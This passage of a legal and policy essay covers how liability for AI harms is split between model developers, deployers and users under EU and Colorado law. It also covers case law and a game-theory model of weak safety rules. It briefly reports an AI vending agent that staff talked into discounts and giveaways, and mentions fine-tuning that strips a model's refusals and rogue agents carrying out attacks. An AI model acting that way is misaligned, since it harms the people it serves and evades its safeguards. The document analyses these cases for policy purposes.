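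Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how much control the provider keeps. The European Union suggests that a provider running its system through a website could follow up reports of misuse. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for instance as open source.

The amendment also works around the difficulty, which Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, that a model cannot detect whether the person in an image has consented. If a provider intends its system for realistic sexual images, it should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that person's consent. The ban is probably the Act's best example of duties that match what each party can do. Lawmakers could write it because they had one specific harm in mind, and they would find it hard to be this precise about every harm a general-purpose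 model might cause.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required both developers and deployers to take care to avoid unlawful discrimination by automated systems. Government Technology reports that the state postponed its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The law never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that dropped the duty of care.

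The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and access to health care. If a bank uses another company's software to score loan applicants, the developer must tell the bank what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and how a person should review its results. The developer must also tell the bank about significant updates. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

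The bank must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, if it turns someone down, explain the tool's role within 30 days. The applicant can then correct false personal data and ask for a human review, which the bank must offer as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output, although an outsider will find it hard to prove that a reviewer deferred to the tool.

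The law also ties duties to knowledge. A company that supplies a component, which could be a foundation model, counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted that component for use in a covered tool. It does not count as a developer if someone built the component into such a tool without the supplier's actual knowledge.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation, where correction is possible, before suing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law creates no new right for individuals to sue, but it sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in suits under existing discrimination law.

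Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes this as a change from joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from either party, to comparative fault, under which each party pays its own share. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the parties cannot shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract. A large developer therefore cannot use its bargaining power to make a small customer pay the developer's share of those claims.

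The duties are due to start on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November 2026. Enforcement may come later. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law in April, and LawFuel reported in June that the resulting pause in enforcement also covers the new law. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules to request an injunction, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended on 8 October.

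The state published a draft of those rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general's department said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Companies in Colorado may therefore have duties in January that the state cannot yet enforce.

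### Getting information to the party that needs it

Dividing duties by what each party knows and controls works only if the party with control gets the relevant information. In Colorado, a bank must give a rejected applicant the AI tool's version number and the sources of personal data only to the extent that the developer has supplied them. A developer that withholds something must say so, but the applicant may still go without an explanation.

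The EU has strengthened its rules on sharing information. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or tools must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. When a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Companies that breach either duty can now be fined.

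However, the same amendment postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules, so these duties will not apply before December 2027. Until then, firms that build on a general-purpose model depend mainly on the documentation that Article 53 requires, which does not have to include error rates. A firm that receives too little documentation can complain to the AI Office, but it may not be able to tell that something is missing.

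Even full disclosure transfers only what someone already knows. If a developer tested its model on clean transcripts, disclosure would not reveal an error that appears only when the model receives a garbled one.

Information about failures also has to pass from deployers back to developers, and the laws do less to ensure this. The AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to report problems to the system's provider, but it does not clearly require the provider to pass them on to the developer of the underlying model. Colorado's documentation duties run only from developer to deployer. The Berkeley guidance recommends upward reports, but it is voluntary. Without such reports, a developer may keep distributing a model with a fault that several of its customers have separately discovered.

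### When each party can leave the work to another

Both laws let a developer avoid certain duties by stating what its product is not for. In the EU, an original provider that has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one need not help a customer that does so anyway. In Colorado, a developer must provide documentation only for the uses for which it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool. An employer that ranks job applicants with an ordinary chatbot could therefore face most of the legal burden in either place and have little right to help from the chatbot's maker.

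These exemptions are reasonable because a developer cannot prepare useful instructions for a purpose it has forbidden, and it should be free to stay out of a market it does not understand. Without these exemptions, developers might withdraw general-purpose products or tightly restrict their uses.

But a ban in the terms of use doesn't stop people from pasting CVs into a chatbot, and a developer that runs the chatbot itself may be able to see them doing it. Under the Berkeley rule, being able to detect this would give the developer some responsibility to act on it. The two laws give more weight to the developer's stated intentions. That makes its duties more predictable, but it also rewards a developer for banning a use and then not checking whether anyone obeys the ban.

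Supervision can have similar gaps. Since the amendment, the AI Office has also supervised many systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities still supervise most systems that run on another company's model. If the scribe counted as high-risk, a national authority would examine the product and the AI Office would examine the model. They might have to combine their findings if the product and the model both contributed to an error.

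### AI agents

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act rests on assumptions that fit agents poorly: that somebody can define a system's boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks will stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. An agent may learn from its interactions, start using new tools and pursue a goal by steps that nobody specified.

The paper's main example is a set of trials in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude was good at finding products employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who talked it into them. An improved version performed much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

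The losses were trivial, but the difference in results between the two offices is a problem for any scheme that relies on documentation. Anthropic had trained the model and tested the agent, and could truthfully have reported good results. The newspaper knew its own staff but had little reason to expect that they would get a free games console out of the machine. The failure came from the combination of this agent and these users, and it became visible only after the staff started using the machine.

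Reed and colleagues describe the problem as a split between two kinds of autonomy. The user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and may use other AI systems or outside tools. Its behavior can also change as its interactions accumulate. Asking the agent why it did something may not help, because its explanation may not match how it reached the decision.

These features create difficulties under the AI Act. Article 25 calls for a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its tools, but an agent might select a tool that its provider has never heard of. One sentence from a user could also lead an agent without a fixed purpose into a high-risk use, and it would then be unclear whether the user had changed the system's purpose and become its provider.

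Enforcement can also be slow. If a national authority suspects a breach by a system under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to step in. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and an agent can make many purchases or decisions in that time.

The Berkeley rule works somewhat better because it assigns tasks rather than relying on labels such as "provider". The company that operates an agent can usually record its actions, limit its spending and shut it down. The developer can test how easily strangers persuade the model to ignore its instructions. For the vending machine, a spending limit would have been easy to set and would have worked even if no one had foreseen the fish purchase. A similar limit is harder to find for an agent that drafts medical notes or screens job applicants, where a single plausible sentence may cause the harm.

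## The case for making those who profit bear the cost of harm

Even if every party in the supply chain does the safety work that suits it, some patients will still be harmed. The profit principle is that the companies that earn money from the product should pay for that harm. Its supporters appeal to fairness, incentives and the ability to pay. People often treat these as one argument, although they can imply that different companies should pay.

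The fairness argument is that whoever profits from an activity should also bear the losses it causes. A firm that sells an AI scribe to hundreds of hospitals can be fairly sure that its product will harm a few patients. It seems wrong for the firm to keep the revenue while those patients bear the losses, even if it could not have prevented the errors.

The incentive argument is that a firm has more reason to weigh harm against the cost of preventing it if the firm must pay for the harm and can't leave it to others. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why a company would hire human writers, lawyers or doctors if AI were cheaper and also relieved the company of responsibility for mistakes. The incentive argument works only if the party that pays can reduce the risk.

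The third argument is that a claim against a company with no money is worth very little. Suppose a small software firm has 2 million in assets and insurance, and its product does 10 million of damage. The victims recover at most a fifth of their losses. The firm also has less reason to prevent the damage. It would not spend 3 million on a precaution that was certain to work, because it can never lose more than 2 million. On this view, liability should fall on a party with money or good insurance, which may not be the one that gained most from the product.

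### Enterprise liability

All three arguments are much older than AI. Employers have long had to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and in the early twentieth century workers' compensation laws made them cover industrial injuries regardless of fault. Legal scholars use the term enterprise liability for the general idea that a business should bear the cost of the accidents its activity typically causes and treat it like any other cost of production.

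The best-known American statement of the idea is Justice Roger Traynor's concurrence in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case brought by a waitress who was injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. California's Supreme Court upheld her award under ordinary negligence law, but Traynor argued that the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been careless. He reasoned that the manufacturer was in the best position to reduce the hazard, and that it could insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, whereas a single injury might ruin the person who suffered it. He added that a victim can hardly know the manufacturing process well enough to identify what went wrong. This is at least as true for someone harmed by a language model.

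The court in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) based liability more on fairness than on deterrence. A drunken sailor returning at night to a Coast Guard ship under repair opened the valves of the drydock holding it and flooded the dock. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would lead to better precautions. He held it liable anyway, reasoning that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents characteristic of its activities. The Coast Guard makes no profit, so liability in this case depended on running the activity rather than profiting from it.

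The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) follows the same reasoning. It begins by stating that liability without fault is the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk" in modern technological production.

### Who profits from a model

In the hospital case, the software firm, the developer and the hospital all gain from the scribe. Few reliable figures show how revenue is split between model developers and application companies, partly because the large developers are also application companies. A developer's total revenue can include both payments from firms that build on its model and subscriptions to its own chatbot.

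Revenue is also a poor guide to profit. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the leading developers and their cloud partners are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next generation of systems. A developer may therefore collect billions in revenue and still make a loss, while a firm with one modest product makes a profit. If liability were based strictly on profit, the developer would owe nothing. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by using revenue to identify large developers.

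Whoever pays compensation may not bear the cost in the end. A developer that expects to pay it can raise its prices, the software firm can pass the increase on to the hospital, and in a public health service the taxpayer pays. Traynor would not have objected, since he wanted to spread the loss. But passing on the cost weakens the claim that liability takes money from those who profit.

### How contracts move the loss

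Companies also use contracts to decide who bears a loss. In a disclaimer, the seller declines to promise a certain quality. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses or legal costs. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms capped liability, with some exceptions, at about what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. Both companies promised to cover customers against certain intellectual property claims but made no similar general promise for injuries.

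Suppose the scribe's maker pays 200,000 a year for access to a language model. A court orders the firm to pay an injured patient 1.5 million, and the firm can prove that the model was at fault. Under such a cap, it recovers 200,000 from the developer and has to find the other 1.3 million itself. If it cannot, the patient does not receive the full award.

A big bank may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, but a start-up usually has to accept the standard terms. Generous terms can also favour the largest developers, as the German AI Association warned in 2023, because few others can afford to offer them.

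Contracts can also shift losses to a product's users. JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses that its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Competition may limit this practice, especially where customers notice the terms and can go elsewhere. Schneier discusses a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build agents that make purchases for people, and asks why anyone would trust the system if Visa would not take responsibility for unwanted purchases.

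The patient in intensive care has no contract with the software firm or the developer. The companies' terms generally cannot remove her claim, but they may determine which company pays in the end and whether it has enough money to do so.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect or that the law requires. The rules cover products that companies first supply or bring into use after 8 December 2026.

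The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It treats as manufacturers both the provider of an AI system and a company that puts its own name on a product somebody else made. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, the injured person can claim the full amount from the maker of either the product or the component. Whichever company pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law.

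If the missed allergy had happened in an EU country under these rules, the patient could sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the scribe. She could also sue the developer of the language model if a defect in the model made the scribe defective. The developer would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the scribe's design or the firm's instructions. If the developer was based outside the EU, she might be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead. The doctor's failure to check the note would not reduce what the companies owed her, although they might seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

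She would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. It is harder to say whether a false sentence in a medical note is a defect at all. The directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and courts will have to decide how that exclusion applies to a program whose purpose is to produce text.

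Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. This test depends on risk, whereas the Commission uses a computing-power threshold to decide who provides a modified model under the AI Act. A short fine-tuning run that removed a model's refusals could therefore make a firm liable as a manufacturer even if the run fell far below that threshold. The firm can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product it had not changed.

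Contracts cannot limit any of these claims by an injured person, and national law cannot cap them. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves. The directive specifically allows a manufacturer to waive by contract its right to recover compensation from a small software maker whose component it uses. This fits the ability-to-pay argument, since the victim can still recover from the larger company.

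But the directive can also make very small firms liable. Alex Januschewsky wrote *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) as an Austrian sole trader who builds software with Anthropic's coding tool and was about to test a first app with outside users. Januschewsky argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small software businesses. The law treats such a developer as the manufacturer, however little the app earns. Austria had not presented its implementing bill to parliament by 4 December, so people injured there may at first have to rely on older law.

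The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A customer whose AI agent wasted their savings would have to rely on contract law or another national rule, a point ActuIA makes about agents that companies sell under their own brand.

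### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill some of these gaps. Claimants would still have had to show fault, but the directive would have given them better access to evidence and let courts presume, in some cases, that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its campaign to simplify EU law.

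The withdrawal divided the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

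Kokalari's answer is convincing for safety obligations but less so for compensation. The AI Act lets people complain to an authority and lets authorities fine companies, but it does not compensate anyone who is injured. Van Sparrentak also wanted a new law to cover development and testing, where there is a gap in the current rules. The Product Liability Directive applies to products on the market or in service, so it is unlikely to help a business that an experimental agent attacks from a developer's test environment. The Directive does not compensate businesses in any case.

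Views on this question do not divide entirely along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named Axel Voss, a centre-right MEP, among those who saw gaps in the law after the recent incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

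On 30 September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that they wanted this liability to apply to the makers and users of these models, and expected it to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Their argument is about incentives and has little to do with who profits. An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under principles drawn from product liability.

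California's SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### What courts have decided

Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after a death in the family and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia summarised the airline's defence as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

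Schneier takes the case as a sign that companies owe a duty of care for the chatbots they use, and argues that the law should treat an AI agent like a human agent acting for whoever deploys it. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot's developer was not a party. The decision held the deployer liable to its customer but did not settle whether the deployer can recover the money from its supplier.

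*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of suppliers more directly. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it contributed technology to the service. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. It accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, and allowed her to argue that Google was liable as a component maker.

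In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case before trial, along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but no court decided whether the app was defective or how much responsibility Google had. Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

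A German court went further on 28 May 2026, in a case about the AI summaries Google displays above its search results. Two affiliated Munich publishers found that the summaries linked them to scams and subscription traps, apparently because the AI had confused them with other companies. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search. The publishers complained on 2 February, and Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used. They then used its online form, and Google did not respond until 24 February, when it asked for more information.

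The judgment, LG München I (2026), barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no damages, because the publishers had asked only for an interim injunction. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, although Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and was responsible only once somebody had pointed out an obvious violation.

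The Munich court based Google's liability for its AI Overviews on authorship and control, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. Google had introduced the system, controlled its algorithms and produced statements that did not appear in any of the sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* adds that the court thought Google could have checked the summary against those sources without contacting anybody. Commentators have often quoted the court's remark that the service is "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which sounds like the profit principle. According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), the court made this remark when discussing free speech, to explain why the summaries deserved less protection than a person's opinion.

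It is too early to say that German courts are converging on this view, as Vetrugno does, citing related rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. On 1 June, a Berlin court declined to treat similar summaries as the search company's own statements, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other websites. Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two rulings, points out that the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the decisions do not flatly contradict each other. Google said it would appeal in the Munich case, and the Hamm case may reach Germany's highest civil court.

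Schneier estimates that Google's search summaries contain 16,000 errors a second, based on a 10% error rate and more than five trillion searches a year. The true number is lower because the estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. Most errors are harmless, but if even a tiny fraction cause harm, they could lead to many legal claims. Google could remove the summaries and still have a search engine, but a chatbot company can't remove generated answers because they are its whole product.

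In Munich and British Columbia, the company that profited from the service also controlled it, so the courts did not have to choose between the two principles. Supply chains are harder cases because one company can profit from a service that another controls.

### When profit points to the wrong party

When a hospital ignores the software firm's warning and uses the scribe in a busy children's clinic, the firm still earns from every consultation there. If the firm alone pays for any harm, the hospital has little reason to stop. The firm may raise its prices for every customer, including those that use the product properly, or it may stop selling to hospitals with children's clinics.

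This is a serious objection to the incentive argument, which should place liability on the least-cost avoider, not the party with the highest income. It weakens the fairness argument less, because fairness between a firm and an injured patient does not depend on who could have prevented the injury. A law can try to satisfy both arguments by letting the patient recover damages from the firm and the firm then recover them from the hospital. That takes two disputes instead of one, and the firm bears the loss if its claim against the hospital fails.

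The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption will usually cover non-profit organisations. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the software. This is consistent with the profit principle, but someone who downloads a free model and is injured using it may have no manufacturer to sue.

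The exemption does not cover all free software, because supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity, for instance if the supplier collects users' personal data for its own purposes. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might therefore be liable, although courts have yet to decide such a case. *Bushey* suggests that liability need not depend on profit, since the Coast Guard had to pay for the risks of its activity without earning anything from it. But applying that reasoning to a volunteer who publishes a model could discourage useful work and produce little compensation, because the volunteer probably has no money.

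### Negligence as an alternative

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would keep negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Many legal scholars prefer some form of strict liability for AI, but Ramakrishnan argues that it could reduce the benefits that go to people other than the developers.

Suppose a developer can offer a model that finds security flaws in software. The model is worth 10 million to society, counting the businesses it protects, but the developer would earn only 2 million of that. Criminals would misuse it and cause 3 million of harm despite every reasonable safeguard, so releasing it would bring society a net gain of 7 million. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would lose 1 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it. Under a negligence rule, it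 would release the model, because it would not be liable if it had taken reasonable care.

| Invented case | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's income | 2 million | 2 million |
| Compensation it pays | 3 million | 0 |
| Developer's result if it releases | −1 million | 2 million |
| Likely decision | Withhold | Release |
| Net benefit to society | 0 | 7 million |

In this example the criminals' victims get nothing from the developer, which supporters of enterprise liability would consider unfair. A negligence rule also works badly if the harm is larger than anyone expected. If the harm came to 12 million, society would be better off without the model, but the developer would still earn its 2 million unless a court decided that releasing the model was itself careless.

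Negligence has the advantage of covering more situations than product liability, which usually requires somebody to supply a product commercially. A developer can also cause harm by running a dangerous model internally, failing to protect it from theft, releasing it openly, or giving a customer access to abilities the customer should not have. Negligence law can deal with all of these if the developer was careless, whether or not it made any money.

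Ramakrishnan accepts that existing American negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a badly trained AI sales agent might have no negligence claim. Courts could solve this by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

The other weakness is that victims need evidence of what the developer did wrong, which can be slow and expensive to collect. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. This brings negligence closer to strict liability in the most shocking cases. It would do less for the patient with the penicillin allergy, because a plausible but false sentence is a less obvious malfunction.

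American claimants also face other obstacles. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) notes that some laws require proof of a defendant's state of mind, and that constitutional protection for speech may cover a model's output. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

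### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Ramakrishnan's most worrying point, which applies to liability in general, is that a developer that investigates a new risk may produce evidence that a claimant later uses against it. If a developer tests whether its model can help somebody make a biological weapon and finds that it can, the report shows that the developer knew of the danger. If the developer never runs the test, a claimant has to prove that it should have known. Society depends heavily on developers to discover such risks because few outsiders have the necessary access or expertise.

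The threat of liability can also make companies more careful. Ramakrishnan suggests it may be one reason parts of the industry take some risks seriously, and mentions that Anthropic delayed the public release of a model with exceptional hacking abilities. There is little evidence on how these two effects compare.

Legal rules can weaken a company's incentive to avoid learning about defects in its products. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, judged by the most advanced knowledge available to anyone rather than by what the company knew. The provider of a language model that invents details could hardly use this defence, since the problem is well known. But companies may still have a reason not to investigate, because courts can order them to disclose internal reports that could help a claimant prove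 a defect.

Ramakrishnan therefore regards liability as a backstop and wants government bodies or independent experts to make sure developers investigate their models before anybody gets hurt. If the law requires a test, a developer can no longer protect itself by skipping it. The developer would still have a reason to design the test to find as little as possible, so the outside experts would need a say in how it is done.

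## Whether a duty on one party weakens the safety effort of another

How much a company spends on safety depends partly on what it expects other companies to do. If a law required software firms to make their AI scribes safe, the developer of the underlying language model might do less to stop the model from inventing details, knowing that its customers would have to catch them. The finished product could then be less safe than before, even if every software firm obeyed the law.

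*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how a duty on one party could weaken another's safety effort. It was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 July 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, quotes Laufer as calling such regulation "a tool for the general provider to offload the safety burden". The finding is narrower than Yildirim's headline, as it concerns weak rules aimed mainly at downstream companies. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that "weak" means a minimum no higher than the level of safety the companies would have reached without any rule.

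### A game between two firms

The game has two players. One is the developer of a general-purpose model, and the other is a "domain specialist", a firm that adapts the model for one field, like the maker of the scribe. They play in four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
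3. The developer invests in safety and brings the model up to a certain level.
4. The specialist sees that level, adds to it if it wants to, and sells the product.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, which leaves out everything except safety, the developer (G, for "generalist") and the specialist (D) earn:

*U*<sub>G</sub> = δ*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>β<sub>0</sub>²

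*U*<sub>D</sub> = (1 − δ)*r*β<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>1</sub>(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>0</sub>)²

Here β<sub>0</sub> is the level of safety when the developer has finished, and β<sub>1</sub> is the level in the final product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue of *r*. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue, and the specialist receives the rest. The coefficients *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> set how expensive safety work is for each firm. The formulas square the amount of safety each firm adds, so each further improvement costs the firm more than the last.

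### A weak floor that lowers safety

Suppose that *r*, *c*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>1</sub> all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Without any rules, the specialist receives 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds. It stops at 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than it brings in. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. Final safety and revenue are therefore both 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, on safety, which leaves it with 0.1875.

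Now the regulator requires the specialist to sell nothing with a safety level below 0.45. The product already exceeds this, but the developer can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to supply the whole 0.45 if it wants to sell. The developer earns half of 0.45, or 0.225, which is more than before. The specialist also receives 0.225 but spends 0.2025, so it keeps only 0.0225. That is still better than leaving the market, so the specialist stays and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

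The developer could not have done this without the floor, which helps it by forcing the specialist to fill the gap. Without the floor, if the developer had invested nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125.

A developer that invests nothing earns half the floor, so investing nothing is more profitable only if half the floor exceeds 0.1875, which means a floor above 0.375. Lower floors change nothing. The specialist can afford to do all the work alone up to a floor of 0.5, where its profit reaches zero. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces final safety to the floor itself. The loss is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety.

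In this example, a first standard that asks for slightly less than the industry already achieves may do harm. This is awkward for cautious regulators, because such a standard seems low-risk.

### Stronger floors, and floors for both firms

Floors above 0.5 work differently. The specialist can no longer afford to do everything, so the developer has to contribute just enough to keep it in the market. The formulas in Laufer and colleagues give these results for the same two firms:

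| Floors | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here, a strong floor on the specialist alone makes the product safer. A floor of 1 doubles the product's safety, and adding a floor for the developer would not increase it further. The developer still leaves much of the work to the specialist, and contributes less than its original 0.25 until the specialist's floor reaches about 0.93, but the specialist more than makes up the difference.

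The two regimes differ in who pays. With a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, the developer takes all the profit. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance feared this in 2023, when it warned that large model providers would shift compliance work onto small firms. The arrangement is also fragile, because a specialist with no profit will leave if its costs are even slightly higher than the developer expected, and then there is no product. If the floor is above 2, the developer can't make a profit either.

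When regulation requires the developer to invest at least 0.5 and the specialist at least 1, each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. This seems odd, because the firms could have made the same investments voluntarily.

The developer and the specialist could not have trusted each other to keep such an agreement. If both promised to add 0.5 and the developer did so, the specialist would do better by adding only 0.25, which would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125. The developer's payoff would be 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. Expecting this, the developer would not invest 0.5. Yildirim compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to betray the other.

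The law solves the problem by making the promise binding, so Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a "commitment device". They suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes call for regulation of their own industry. The firms in the game can agree only on how to split revenue. If they could also write a contract that specified each firm's safety work, and a court could check whether they had done it, they might achieve the same result without a law.

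### How general the effect is

Two theorems extend the example to other costs and revenue rates. According to the first, if both firms receive some of the revenue, there is always a floor below the level of safety without rules that makes the product less safe when it applies to the specialist alone. According to the second, there is always a pair of floors, slightly above what the two firms would do voluntarily, that makes the product safer and leaves both firms better off.

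The theorems show that such floors exist, but not how likely a real regulator is to choose one or how much safety would be lost. In the worked example, the range of harmful floors narrows as the developer's share of the revenue shrinks, because the developer then saves less by cutting its work.

Bargaining can also limit the damage. The example above, with a floor of 0.45, assumed that the firms kept splitting revenue equally, but they negotiate after learning about the rule and might choose a different split. Laufer and colleagues tried three ways of bargaining and found that some floors reduced safety under each of them. In one of their examples, the firms choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, and the floor is 0.49. The developer then receives nearly 88% of the revenue, each firm adds 0.245, and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. Under the same kind of bargaining, the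 range of harmful floors shrinks to between about 0.44 and 0.5. With a lower floor, the firms do better by agreeing on a split that gives the developer no reason to cut back.

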